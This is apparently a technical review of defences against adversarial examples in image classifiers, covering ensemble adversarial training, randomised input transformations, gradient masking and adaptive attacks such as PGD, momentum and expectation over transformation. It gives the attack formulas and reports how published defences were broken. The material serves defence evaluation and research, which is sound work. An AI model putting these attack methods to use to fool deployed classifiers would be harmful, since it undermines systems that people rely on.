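# Ensembling, pre-training and perturbation sampling as extensions of adversarial defences

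## Adversarial examples, the defences being extended and how robustness is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. An adversarial defence is a way of training or running such a model so that its answers stay correct on altered inputs. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made against it, has remained the most effective defence. Since 2017, researchers have tried to improve on it, or sometimes replace it, with three methods: combining several models, starting from a model already trained on other data, and averaging predictions over random perturbations of the input.

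The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) demonstrates the effect on GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The attack shifts every pixel value up or down by the same tiny amount, too little for a person to notice, and the label changes from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) records. All the skill lies in choosing up or down. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that is large when a model with parameters θ does badly on an input x whose correct label is y. The gradient of the loss with respect to x has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The attack uses only the signs:

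$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method needs a single gradient computation. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the examples made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### What the attacker may change and know

A claim of robustness is only meaningful under a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what they know about the model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the permitted inputs as all valid inputs within a distance ε of the original, where ε is the perturbation budget. The literature mostly uses two measures of distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of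 the squared changes).

Many of the field's results come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and for ImageNet 4/255 in ℓ∞. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted these values in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, because the true label should stay the same for any change within them. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and moving all of them by 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can instead use it all to move one value by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits. Robustness in one norm is therefore weak evidence of robustness in the other. Neither norm covers everything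 a real attacker could do to a picture, and Croce and colleagues call resistance to such small changes necessary but not sufficient.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and how the defence works. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows their distribution but not their outcomes on a given run. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses this convention. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and typically sends inputs to the model and reads the scores or labels it returns. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model and uses them on another.

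Transfer attacks are usually much weaker than white-box ones, so stopping them is only weak evidence that a defence is robust. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. A seven-step iterative attack computed on the network itself reduced accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack reduced accuracy to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and only to 86.0% when computed on a copy trained without adversarial examples. One reason transfer attacks are weaker, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, is that two networks with the same architecture can develop very different internal representations if they start from different random parameters.

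### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training in the form that most later work uses, a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the loss under the most harmful change δ that an attacker can make to an image within the budget, given the model's current parameters. For the outer minimum, the trainer chooses parameters that make this worst loss, averaged over the data, as small as possible. If the worst loss on an image really were small, no permitted change to that image could fool the model.

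Exact solutions of the inner problem are out of reach for networks of useful size, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the result to the nearest permitted point. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of its original. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer. PGD can be used to attack a finished model. The defence runs it on every training batch and then makes an ordinary parameter update on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, so each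 parameter update needed seven extra gradient computations.

The case that this procedure solves the min-max problem is partly empirical. Danskin's theorem implies that a parameter update computed at the true inner maximum reduces the worst-case loss. However, its conditions fail for ordinary networks, which are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In experiments, PGD started from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss, with no outliers. This makes it unlikely that following gradients would find a much worse perturbation, though one could still exist. Substitutes for PGD that need less computation did badly in the same experiments. Networks trained on fast-gradient-sign examples at the larger perturbation budgets overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD.

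The resulting CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy against a twenty-step PGD attack. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with standard training. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with standardly trained ones, reports that the newest robust models come closer to standard accuracy but that the gap remains substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

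### The three additions

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one answer, for instance by averaging their class scores. If the models have different weaknesses, a single small change to the input may not mislead enough of them to make the combined answer wrong.

Pre-training means training a model on a large general dataset, with or without adversarial examples, before training it on the target task. Extra data tends to raise both ordinary and robust accuracy, and pre-training is a way to use such data when the target dataset is small.

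Perturbation sampling runs the model on many randomly perturbed copies of one input and averages the predictions or takes the most frequent label. An adversarial change tuned to one exact input may stop working when random noise is added. For some kinds of noise, there is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the answer.

### Robust accuracy, AutoAttack and RobustBench

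The standard measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, an input would count only if no permitted change causes an error, but computing this is intractable in general. Testing with an attack therefore gives an upper bound on the ideal figure, since a better attack might find errors on more inputs. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving, for some inputs, that no permitted change can alter the correct answer.

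A weak or badly tuned attack gives a loose bound, which makes a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein tried to remove the tuning with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with all settings chosen in advance. An input counts as correctly classified only if none of the four makes the model misclassify it.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε. At scheduled checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. One version maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient approaches zero when a model assigns almost all the probability to one class. A defender can make the probabilities this extreme, deliberately or by accident, by multiplying all the class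 scores by a large constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions. The other version therefore uses a ratio of differences between class scores, in which the constant cancels out. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients.

The variety of attacks matters because a network can resist one and fail against another. One network with 93.52% accuracy on clean images kept 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but fell to 0% under Auto-PGD with the other loss. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 deterministic models from published defences. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

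RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed perturbation budgets. It also lists any lower robust accuracy that outside researchers establish, and offers many of the models for download. An early version of the leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, ranks a standardly trained network last for CIFAR-10, with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack. In 2026 RobustBench was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench*.

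Its reliance on one budget has drawn criticism. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that robust accuracy is a curve over ε and that the curves of two models can cross. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. They also object that AutoAttack cannot measure how far it is from the worst case, so a high score can come from a strong defence or a weak attack.

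### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

That last ambiguity is most serious for unusual defences. Three of AutoAttack's four components follow gradients, and a defence can make gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples within the budget. This is called gradient masking. It can result from operations that have no proper derivative, from randomness that changes the gradient at every run, or from very long computations in which gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed, but not proved, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh in part.

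Gradient masking often leaves signs. A one-step attack may outperform an iterative one, a black-box attack may outperform a white-box one, an attack with an unlimited budget may fail on some inputs, or random search may find errors that gradient steps missed. These signs are useful, but their absence is only weak evidence that a defence is free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that such signs do not cover every case and cannot serve as a conclusive test. Their warning is about defences that inject random noise.

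Croce and colleagues dealt with the problem by excluding models from the leaderboard if their gradients are generally zero, if they use any randomness when they classify, or if they run an optimisation loop on each input. They argued that no standard test is reliable for such models. The rule against randomness excludes most perturbation sampling, so evidence on that method must come from other sources.

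Even a model that satisfies the rules can appear more robust than it is. A defence called k-winners-take-all keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which outputs are kept, so the model's scores change abruptly and the gradient at a point is accurate only in a tiny region around it. For one such network, the published robust accuracy was 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced it to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning when Square Attack finds noticeably more errors than the gradient-based attacks.

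Tramèr and colleagues also attacked another network of the same design, which combined k-winners-take-all with adversarial training and had a claimed robust accuracy of 50.0%. They estimated the average slope of the loss from 20,000 random perturbations around each point, which smooths out the jumps, and followed that slope. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, so the network was less robust than it would have been with adversarial training alone.

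This was an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence it targets. The same team applied the approach to thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of every one, even though nearly all the original papers had reported adaptive attacks of their own. The usual mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein propose their own tool only as the minimum test that any new defence should face.

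Tests of ensembles, pre-training and perturbation sampling should check whether the gain in robustness remains when the attacker knows about the addition. Against an ensemble, such an attacker computes gradients through the combined output instead of attacking one member and hoping that the result transfers. Against a pre-trained model, they may have the public parameters from which further training began. Against perturbation sampling, they average gradients over many draws of the noise, a technique called expectation over transformation. The robustness that remains should be compared with that of the same defence without the addition, at the same budget and under an equally strong attack.

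## Training on other models' attacks and stacking weak defences, 2017 to 2018

In 2017, researchers tried two ways of extending defences: using several models as sources of attacks during training, and combining several parts into one system that gives the answer. The first arose because adversarial training with PGD took a lot of computation, and nobody had yet made it work on ImageNet. Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio of Google Brain had instead trained an ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, on adversarial examples that took one gradient computation each. The network resisted single-step attacks but not iterative ones. Because iterative attacks did not transfer reliably between models, the three expected the network to withstand attackers who lacked its parameters. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that it did not, and proposed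 using other models as sources of attacks during training.

### How single-step training goes wrong

The training attack was a variant of the fast gradient sign method. It moves the image towards the class that the model considers least likely, written here as y_LL:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

The attack relies on the loss being roughly linear around x, so that the gradient at x is a good guide to the whole region within the budget. Training on x' can therefore reach a low loss in two very different ways. The model may become robust, so that no permitted change raises the loss much. Or the loss may curve so sharply close to the image that the gradient there is misleading:

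$$L(\theta, x', y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this second solution a degenerate minimum. It is possible because the parameters being trained also determine the attack. An update can therefore lower the loss by weakening the attack, which results in unintended gradient masking.

They found it in the Google Brain network. The single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on a standard Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The adversarially trained network had larger gradients on average, so its loss was not simply flat near the images.

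At a budget of 16/256 in ℓ∞, the network misclassified 26.6% of the adversarial examples computed on itself but 36.3% of those computed on Inception v4, an undefended network. An attacker without the network's parameters thus did better than one who had them. The examples computed on the network were also weak against other models, so it had not merely memorised one kind of perturbation. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on a standard Inception v3.

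A small change to the attack removed most of the apparent robustness. The attacker first moves every pixel value up or down at random by half the budget to leave the sharply curved region, then takes one gradient step with the other half. This raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random start reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient at the original image. Training on the improved single-step attack didn't protect networks against multi-step attacks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network trained this way classified over 90% of the single-step examples correctly, but only 18.0% under a 20-step PGD attack.

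### Examples from fixed outside models

Ensemble adversarial training computes some of its training examples on other networks, which are already trained and stay fixed. Single-step adversarial examples replace half of the images in each batch, and their source varies between batches, from the network being trained to one of the outside networks. Updating the network's parameters cannot weaken examples from an outside network, so the network can lower its loss on them only by classifying them correctly. The outside networks are used only during training, so the finished defence is a single network that needs no extra computation to run.

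The argument for this method includes a theorem. Informally, a model that is robust to the attacks from the fixed networks will have bounded error on a future attack that is not "much stronger" on average. The formal version borrows from domain adaptation, the study of models that meet different data in use than in training. Suppose that N training examples come in equal numbers from k fixed attacks. With probability at least 1 − η, every model h in the class under consideration satisfies

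$$|\hat R(h) - R^*(h)| \le \mathrm{disc} + 2R_N + O\big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)/N}\big)$$

where R̂ is the average loss on the training examples, R* is the expected loss under the future attack, and R_N measures how flexible the class of models is and shrinks as N grows. The remaining term, disc, compares the future attack with each training attack. It takes the two models in the class whose rate of agreement differs most between the two attacks, and averages that difference over the k training attacks. It is small if attacks that one model withstands better than another in training tend to keep that order later.

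The bound depends on this condition, which a defender can't check before seeing the attack. For a class as flexible as deep networks, some pair of models will probably behave very differently on two attacks, which would make the bound too loose to guarantee much. The theorem also assumes the future attack is fixed in advance, whereas a white-box attacker computes it from the finished model. Tramèr and colleagues considered stronger guarantees out of reach for ImageNet and relied on experiments there.

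The table below shows the error rates from those experiments, in per cent. The last column gives the highest error over 20 transfer attacks, all computed on networks that were not used in training.

| Network and training | Unaltered images | White-box, single-step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
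| Inception v3, two outside networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, three outside networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step adversarial | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, two outside networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The method clearly helped against transfer attacks and slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. Adding a third outside network barely changed the transfer error but greatly raised the white-box error, because fewer of the training examples were then computed on the network being trained. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from computing training attacks on other models, and that variety among those models added little.

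Ensemble adversarial training did not help against stronger white-box attacks. Iterative attacks and the random-start attack caused about as many errors as they did on the network with ordinary single-step training. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) later measured 1.3% accuracy for ensemble adversarial training under white-box attacks that aimed for a chosen wrong class, at budgets up to 16/255, compared with 0.7% for a network with no defence.

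### The NIPS 2017 competition and stronger transfer attacks

The method soon faced independent attackers in a competition that Google Brain organised at NIPS 2017 (the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS). *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the event. Teams submitted attack and defence programs, and the organisers ran every defence on the images from every attack. The ℓ∞ budget varied at random between 4/255 and 16/255, and attack programs could not query the defences. A defence's score was essentially the share of images it classified correctly, averaged over all attacks.

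The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 submissions in the first development round in August 2017, when attackers had no access to it. It scored 95.3%, against 89.9% for the runner-up. Its accuracy on the unaltered images, which the organisers had chosen to be easy, was 97.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then released the model, so attackers could compute gradients on it directly. In the final round, which had 107 defences and 156 attacks, the network served as a baseline and ranked 56th with a score of 77.3%. Attacks had generally improved by then, so the release may not explain the whole drop. Against the most damaging single attack, the network classified only 1.9% of the images correctly.

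Averaging over attacks also made the top defences look stronger than they were, since it counts weak attacks as much as strong ones and a real attacker would use the strongest. The winning defence scored 95.3% on average but 11.8% in its worst case. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) says this defence put a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations in front of each of four classifiers and averaged their class scores. Two of the four classifiers had gone through ensemble adversarial training. The second-placed team put random resizing and padding in front of the released network and scored 92.4% on average, with a worst case of 25.2%. The defence ranked 24th had the highest worst-case score, 53.6%. It also perturbed images at random before passing them to the released network.

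The attack that won both attack tracks was designed to transfer. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual measure of transfer: of the examples that fool the source model, the share that also fool the target. An ordinary iterative attack tends to score low because it fits its perturbation too closely to the source. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, reduced this overfitting by keeping a decaying sum of past gradients:

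$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The factor μ sets how much weight earlier steps keep, and α is the step size. With a standard Inception ResNet v2 as the source, the ordinary iterative attack succeeded on 8.9% of images against Inception v3 trained with two outside networks, and the momentum version succeeded on 26.1%. Against a standard Inception v3, adding momentum raised success from 37.8% to 69.8%. Ensemble adversarial training therefore still offered real protection, but less than the earlier tests had suggested. Dong and colleagues strengthened the attack further by averaging the class scores of several source models and attacking the average.

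Kannan and colleagues directly tested the theorem's condition. They computed an iterative attack on a source network trained on multi-step adversarial examples, unlike any source in the original tests. The ensemble-trained Inception v3's accuracy under transfer attacks fell from 66.6% to 47.1%. They explained that examples from adversarially trained networks transfer better. Training on attacks from undefended networks therefore prepares a model for weaker attacks.

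Kannan and colleagues proposed their own replacement, adversarial logit pairing, which penalises a model for giving different class scores to an image and its adversarial version. They reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack on ImageNet. Within months, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reported 0.1% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

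Defenders continued to use ensemble adversarial training against attackers who lacked the model's parameters. Most winning models in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge used variations of it, according to *Guessing Smart* (2018), which cites personal correspondence with other entrants. Most winning attacks in that contest were PGD transfer attacks computed on large ensembles of adversarially trained networks.

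In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argued that white-box attacks are unrealistic. They built a defence against attacks transferred from public models and tested it with 24 such models and 11 attack algorithms. On ImageNet, the defence kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model. This is a large gain for a defender who can keep the model's parameters secret, but these results don't show how well the defence works when an attacker has them.

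### Joining defences that fail alone

The other approach of 2017 joined several defences at prediction time. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three such combinations against an attacker who knew the whole system. For up to 100 test images per dataset, they searched for the smallest change that would both cause an error and escape detection, by minimising

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,J(x')$$

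where J penalises failure to fool the system and c sets its weight. The measure of strength was the mean ℓ2 length of the successful changes, or distortion. A useful combination should force the attacker to make clearly larger changes than its best part does.

The first combination was feature squeezing, which compares a classifier's class probabilities for the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy passed through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. If the probabilities for any two versions differ by more than a threshold, the system rejects the image as adversarial. The colour reduction and the filter should complement each other, since the first erases small changes to many pixels and the second erases large changes to a few. Its original evaluation had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attacks not designed to evade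 it.

The adaptive attack succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, the mean distortion was 0.214 without any defence, 0.945 with colour reduced to 3 bits, and 0.205 with median filtering. The full system required 0.601, less than colour reduction alone, even though an image that fools the full system will normally be misclassified after colour reduction too. The likely reason is that the attack on colour reduction had not found the smallest changes. Rounding colours removes the gradient, and the attack relied on random restarts to find images that were still misclassified after rounding. The 0.945 figure therefore probably overestimates the distortion needed to defeat colour reduction. On MNIST, the full system did require more distortion than its best part, 4.76 against 3.86.

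He et al. describe all these changes as small, but the CIFAR-10 figure for the full system is slightly above 0.5, the ℓ2 budget that later became standard. Feature squeezing therefore made attacks somewhat harder, but it fell far short of its claimed detection rate.

The second combination, specialists+1, joins a general classifier with specialists that each cover only some of the classes. For every class, one specialist learns the classes most often confused with it under a single-step attack, and another learns all the remaining classes. With ten classes, this makes 21 classifiers. They should disagree on an adversarial example, so low agreement marks the input as suspicious. The attack added up the penalties of all the classifiers able to output the target class. On MNIST, it made them all agree on every image, with a mean distortion of 2.50, which was 81.2% more than a single classifier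 required.

For the third test, He and colleagues combined three published detectors that were not designed to work together. The first was a classifier trained to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones, the second did the same using the protected network's inner layers, and the third estimated how unusual an image's final-layer representation was. The system rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. To attack the system, they turned this rule into an additional class, "adversarial", whose score exceeded all others whenever a detector fired, and then ran their usual attack while avoiding that class. The mean distortion on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18, which they found was hardly more than the strongest single detector required.

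Transfer between the detectors helps explain the small gain. Examples made to evade the first detector also evaded the third 96% of the time, and those made to evade the second did so 92% of the time, so the third added little to either. The first two overlapped less, with examples made to evade one also evading the other 43% or 51% of the time, depending on the direction. An extra detector makes the attack harder only if evading it requires a change that the attacker would not already make to evade the others. Even where the overlap is partial, as with the first two, the attacker can still optimise against all the detectors at once and find a change that evades them all.

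These experiments used small datasets and combined defences that were each weak against an adaptive attacker, so they don't rule out the later approaches of ensembling robust networks or training an ensemble's members to have different weaknesses.

### A transfer-only test in 2026

Some fields still test ensembles only with transfer attacks. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, studied network intrusion detection, where a classifier labels records of network traffic as normal or malicious. She applied eight attack methods to malicious records, using one neural network to compute every perturbation, and tested the altered records on fifteen detectors and several ensembles. She counted an attack as successful if the altered record was labelled as normal.

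Plain ensembles did not help. The attacks' average success rate was 0.56 against single detectors (the paper's abstract gives 0.41) and between 0.52 and 0.60 against three ways of combining nine detectors. PGD examples evaded the ensembles 98% of the time. An ensemble with adversarial training reduced the attacks' average success rate to 0.03.

The plain ensembles' failure is more informative than the adversarially trained ensemble's success. The plain ensembles lost to an attacker who had computed gradients on only one network, and an attacker with full access could do at least as well. The adversarially trained ensemble had learned from examples made by the same eight methods on the same source network as the test examples, so in the terms of the 2017 theorem, the future attack was the training attack. A second classifier could identify the method used on an altered record with 97% accuracy,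 which suggests that the methods leave recognisable patterns. Alatawi limits her claim to this transfer setting and this set of attacks. The 0.03 is good evidence that the ensemble recognises those perturbations, but the experiment did not test attacks that use a different source network or compute gradients through the ensemble itself.

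## Random changes to the input without a guarantee, 2017 to 2023

The random resizing and padding that took second place in the 2017 competition needed no extra training and very little extra computation, as Kurakin and colleagues note. Adding these steps raised the score of the released ensemble-trained network by 15 points, but that was weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about the random layers and could compute gradients through them.

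### What the early defences randomised

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) explained in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* that an iterative attack fits its perturbation closely to one network and one alignment of the pixels, so a small shift may destroy the effect. The first layer of their defence resizes a 299 × 299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side. The second pads it with zeros, at a random position, to 331 × 331. Together, the layers can produce 12,528 patterns. In most experiments the network classified one random pattern per image, whereas the competition entry averaged its predictions over 30 patterns and mirrored the image half of the time.

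The tests used ImageNet images that all the networks classified correctly without the random layers. On unaltered images, the layers lowered the accuracy of Inception v3 by 2.7 percentage points and that of the ensemble-trained network by 0.8. One of the attacks was Carlini and Wagner's iterative method, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Inception v3 with the random layers against attackers who know progressively more about the defence.

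| Attacker computes the examples on | Single-step attack, budget 10/255 | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| The network without random layers | 52.4 | 96.9 |
| One fixed pattern | 51.8 | 97.4 |
| 21 fixed patterns at once | 32.8 | 62.9 |

The ensemble-trained network kept 86.1% against the Carlini-Wagner attack on 21 patterns. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible.

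Accuracy in the table fell steeply once the attacker covered more than one pattern, which in hindsight was a warning sign. The single-step attack also did more damage than the iterative Carlini-Wagner attack. This is a common sign of gradient masking, but it is weaker evidence here because the Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a slight shift of the image can undo it, while the single-step attack uses its whole perturbation budget.

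Cao and Gong (2017) relied on the same fragility in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*. They sampled 10,000 random points around adversarial versions of a handwritten 0, and for most versions the network labelled the majority of the points 0. Their defence therefore draws 1,000 points uniformly from a hypercube around the input, classifies them and returns the most common label. Each pixel value can move by up to r within the hypercube. They set r to the largest value that did not lower accuracy on ordinary validation images, which was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10.

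This left ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90.1%. The Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate at forcing a chosen wrong class fell from 100% to 2.6%. Cao and Gong then tried a version of the attack that requires the wrong class to win by a margin, which pushes the example further past the boundary. This version succeeded every time, with changes about twice as large on average as those needed against the undefended network.

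The doubling was a gain in robustness, as they said, but from a very low base. When any wrong label counted as success, a combination of ℓ2 attacks fooled the defence on every CIFAR-10 image with a mean change of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for the undefended network. Both figures are far below the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Because a majority vote has no useful gradient, the attacker in these tests computed everything on the network without the vote. The attacker also didn't try to optimise over the random points.

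A third design put randomness inside the network. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) added Gaussian noise before every convolution layer during both training and prediction. They averaged the class probabilities over 50 random draws of the noise, though the gain in ordinary accuracy levelled off at about ten. They regard each draw as a different model, so the method gives an ensemble of unlimited size that needs only the memory of one network.

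Training with the noise is essential. When Liu and colleagues added it only at prediction time, accuracy fell to about 20% with no attack at all. They justify the training procedure with Jensen's inequality. Let f_ν(x)_y be the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y under noise ν. Then

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[f_\nu(x)_y\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[-\log f_\nu(x)_y\big]$$

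Training minimises the right-hand side, which is the expected loss of a single noisy network. This is an upper bound on the left-hand side, the loss of the averaged prediction, which explains why ordinary accuracy survives the noise. For robustness, they argue that training with small noise penalises the curvature of the loss, and they equate this with penalising how fast the loss can change. That step assumes a convex loss, but the loss of a deep network is not convex in its input.

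Liu and colleagues reported 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, against 48% for the best earlier defence in their main comparison and 9% for no defence. They adjusted the attack to account for the randomness. However, the comparison fixed the weight that the attack gives to causing an error, but not the size of the change to the input. With a larger weight, their method's accuracy fell to 35%. Adversarial training with PGD, which they plotted separately, did slightly better than their method but took about ten times as long to train.

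### Expectation over transformation

The attack that defeated many of these defences was first developed to make physical objects that fool a classifier. A perturbation computed for one picture tends to fail when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by optimising the average result over random rotations, rescalings, shifts, brightness changes and noise. On 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen target class, the classifier gave the target label for 96.4% of new random transformations on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

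A randomised defence poses the same problem, with the defender in place of the camera. Let t be one random transformation from the defence's distribution T. The attacker looks for a single change δ that does as much harm as possible on average:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\big]$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

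$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta, t(x'), y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_{x'} L(\theta, t_i(x'), y)$$

At each step, the attacker draws k new transformations, applies each one to the current image, and computes the gradient of the loss through both the network and the transformation. The attacker averages the k gradients, takes an ordinary PGD step, and projects the result back into the budget. Averaging tends to cancel gradient components specific to one draw and keep those common to most draws.

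This removes the obstacle that Xie and colleagues had thought decisive. The attacker does not have to try all 12,528 patterns, because the accuracy of an average depends mainly on the size of the sample. Drawing fresh patterns also matters, since Athalye and colleagues found in *Obfuscated Gradients* that the earlier attack on 21 fixed patterns had overfitted to them.

For transformations with no usable derivative, Athalye and colleagues added a second technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real transformation when computing the network's output, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the transformation returns an image that closely resembles its input, the approximation can be the identity function.

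Inception v3 with a randomised defence had kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack by Xie and colleagues. Expectation over transformation reduced this to 0.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in ten out of ten trials, so chance does not explain the result.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of each layer's outputs to zero. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at the same budget when the attacker averaged ten gradients per step. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step and a single draw. Another ICLR 2018 paper had proposed several transformations, including random cropping and rescaling, and credited their success partly to the attacker not knowing the random draws. Their accuracy also fell to 0%, against an attacker who knew the distribution of the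 draws but not the draws themselves in advance.

Athalye and colleagues consider two defences equally robust if both fail at the same perturbation budget, even if one takes longer to attack. Averaging ten gradients takes an attacker ten times the computation, but by this standard that does not make the defence more robust.

### Sampling on top of adversarial training

The random resizing result concerned a network with no other defence. The random layers did not make that network robust, but the result does not show whether they would add robustness to a network that already has some.

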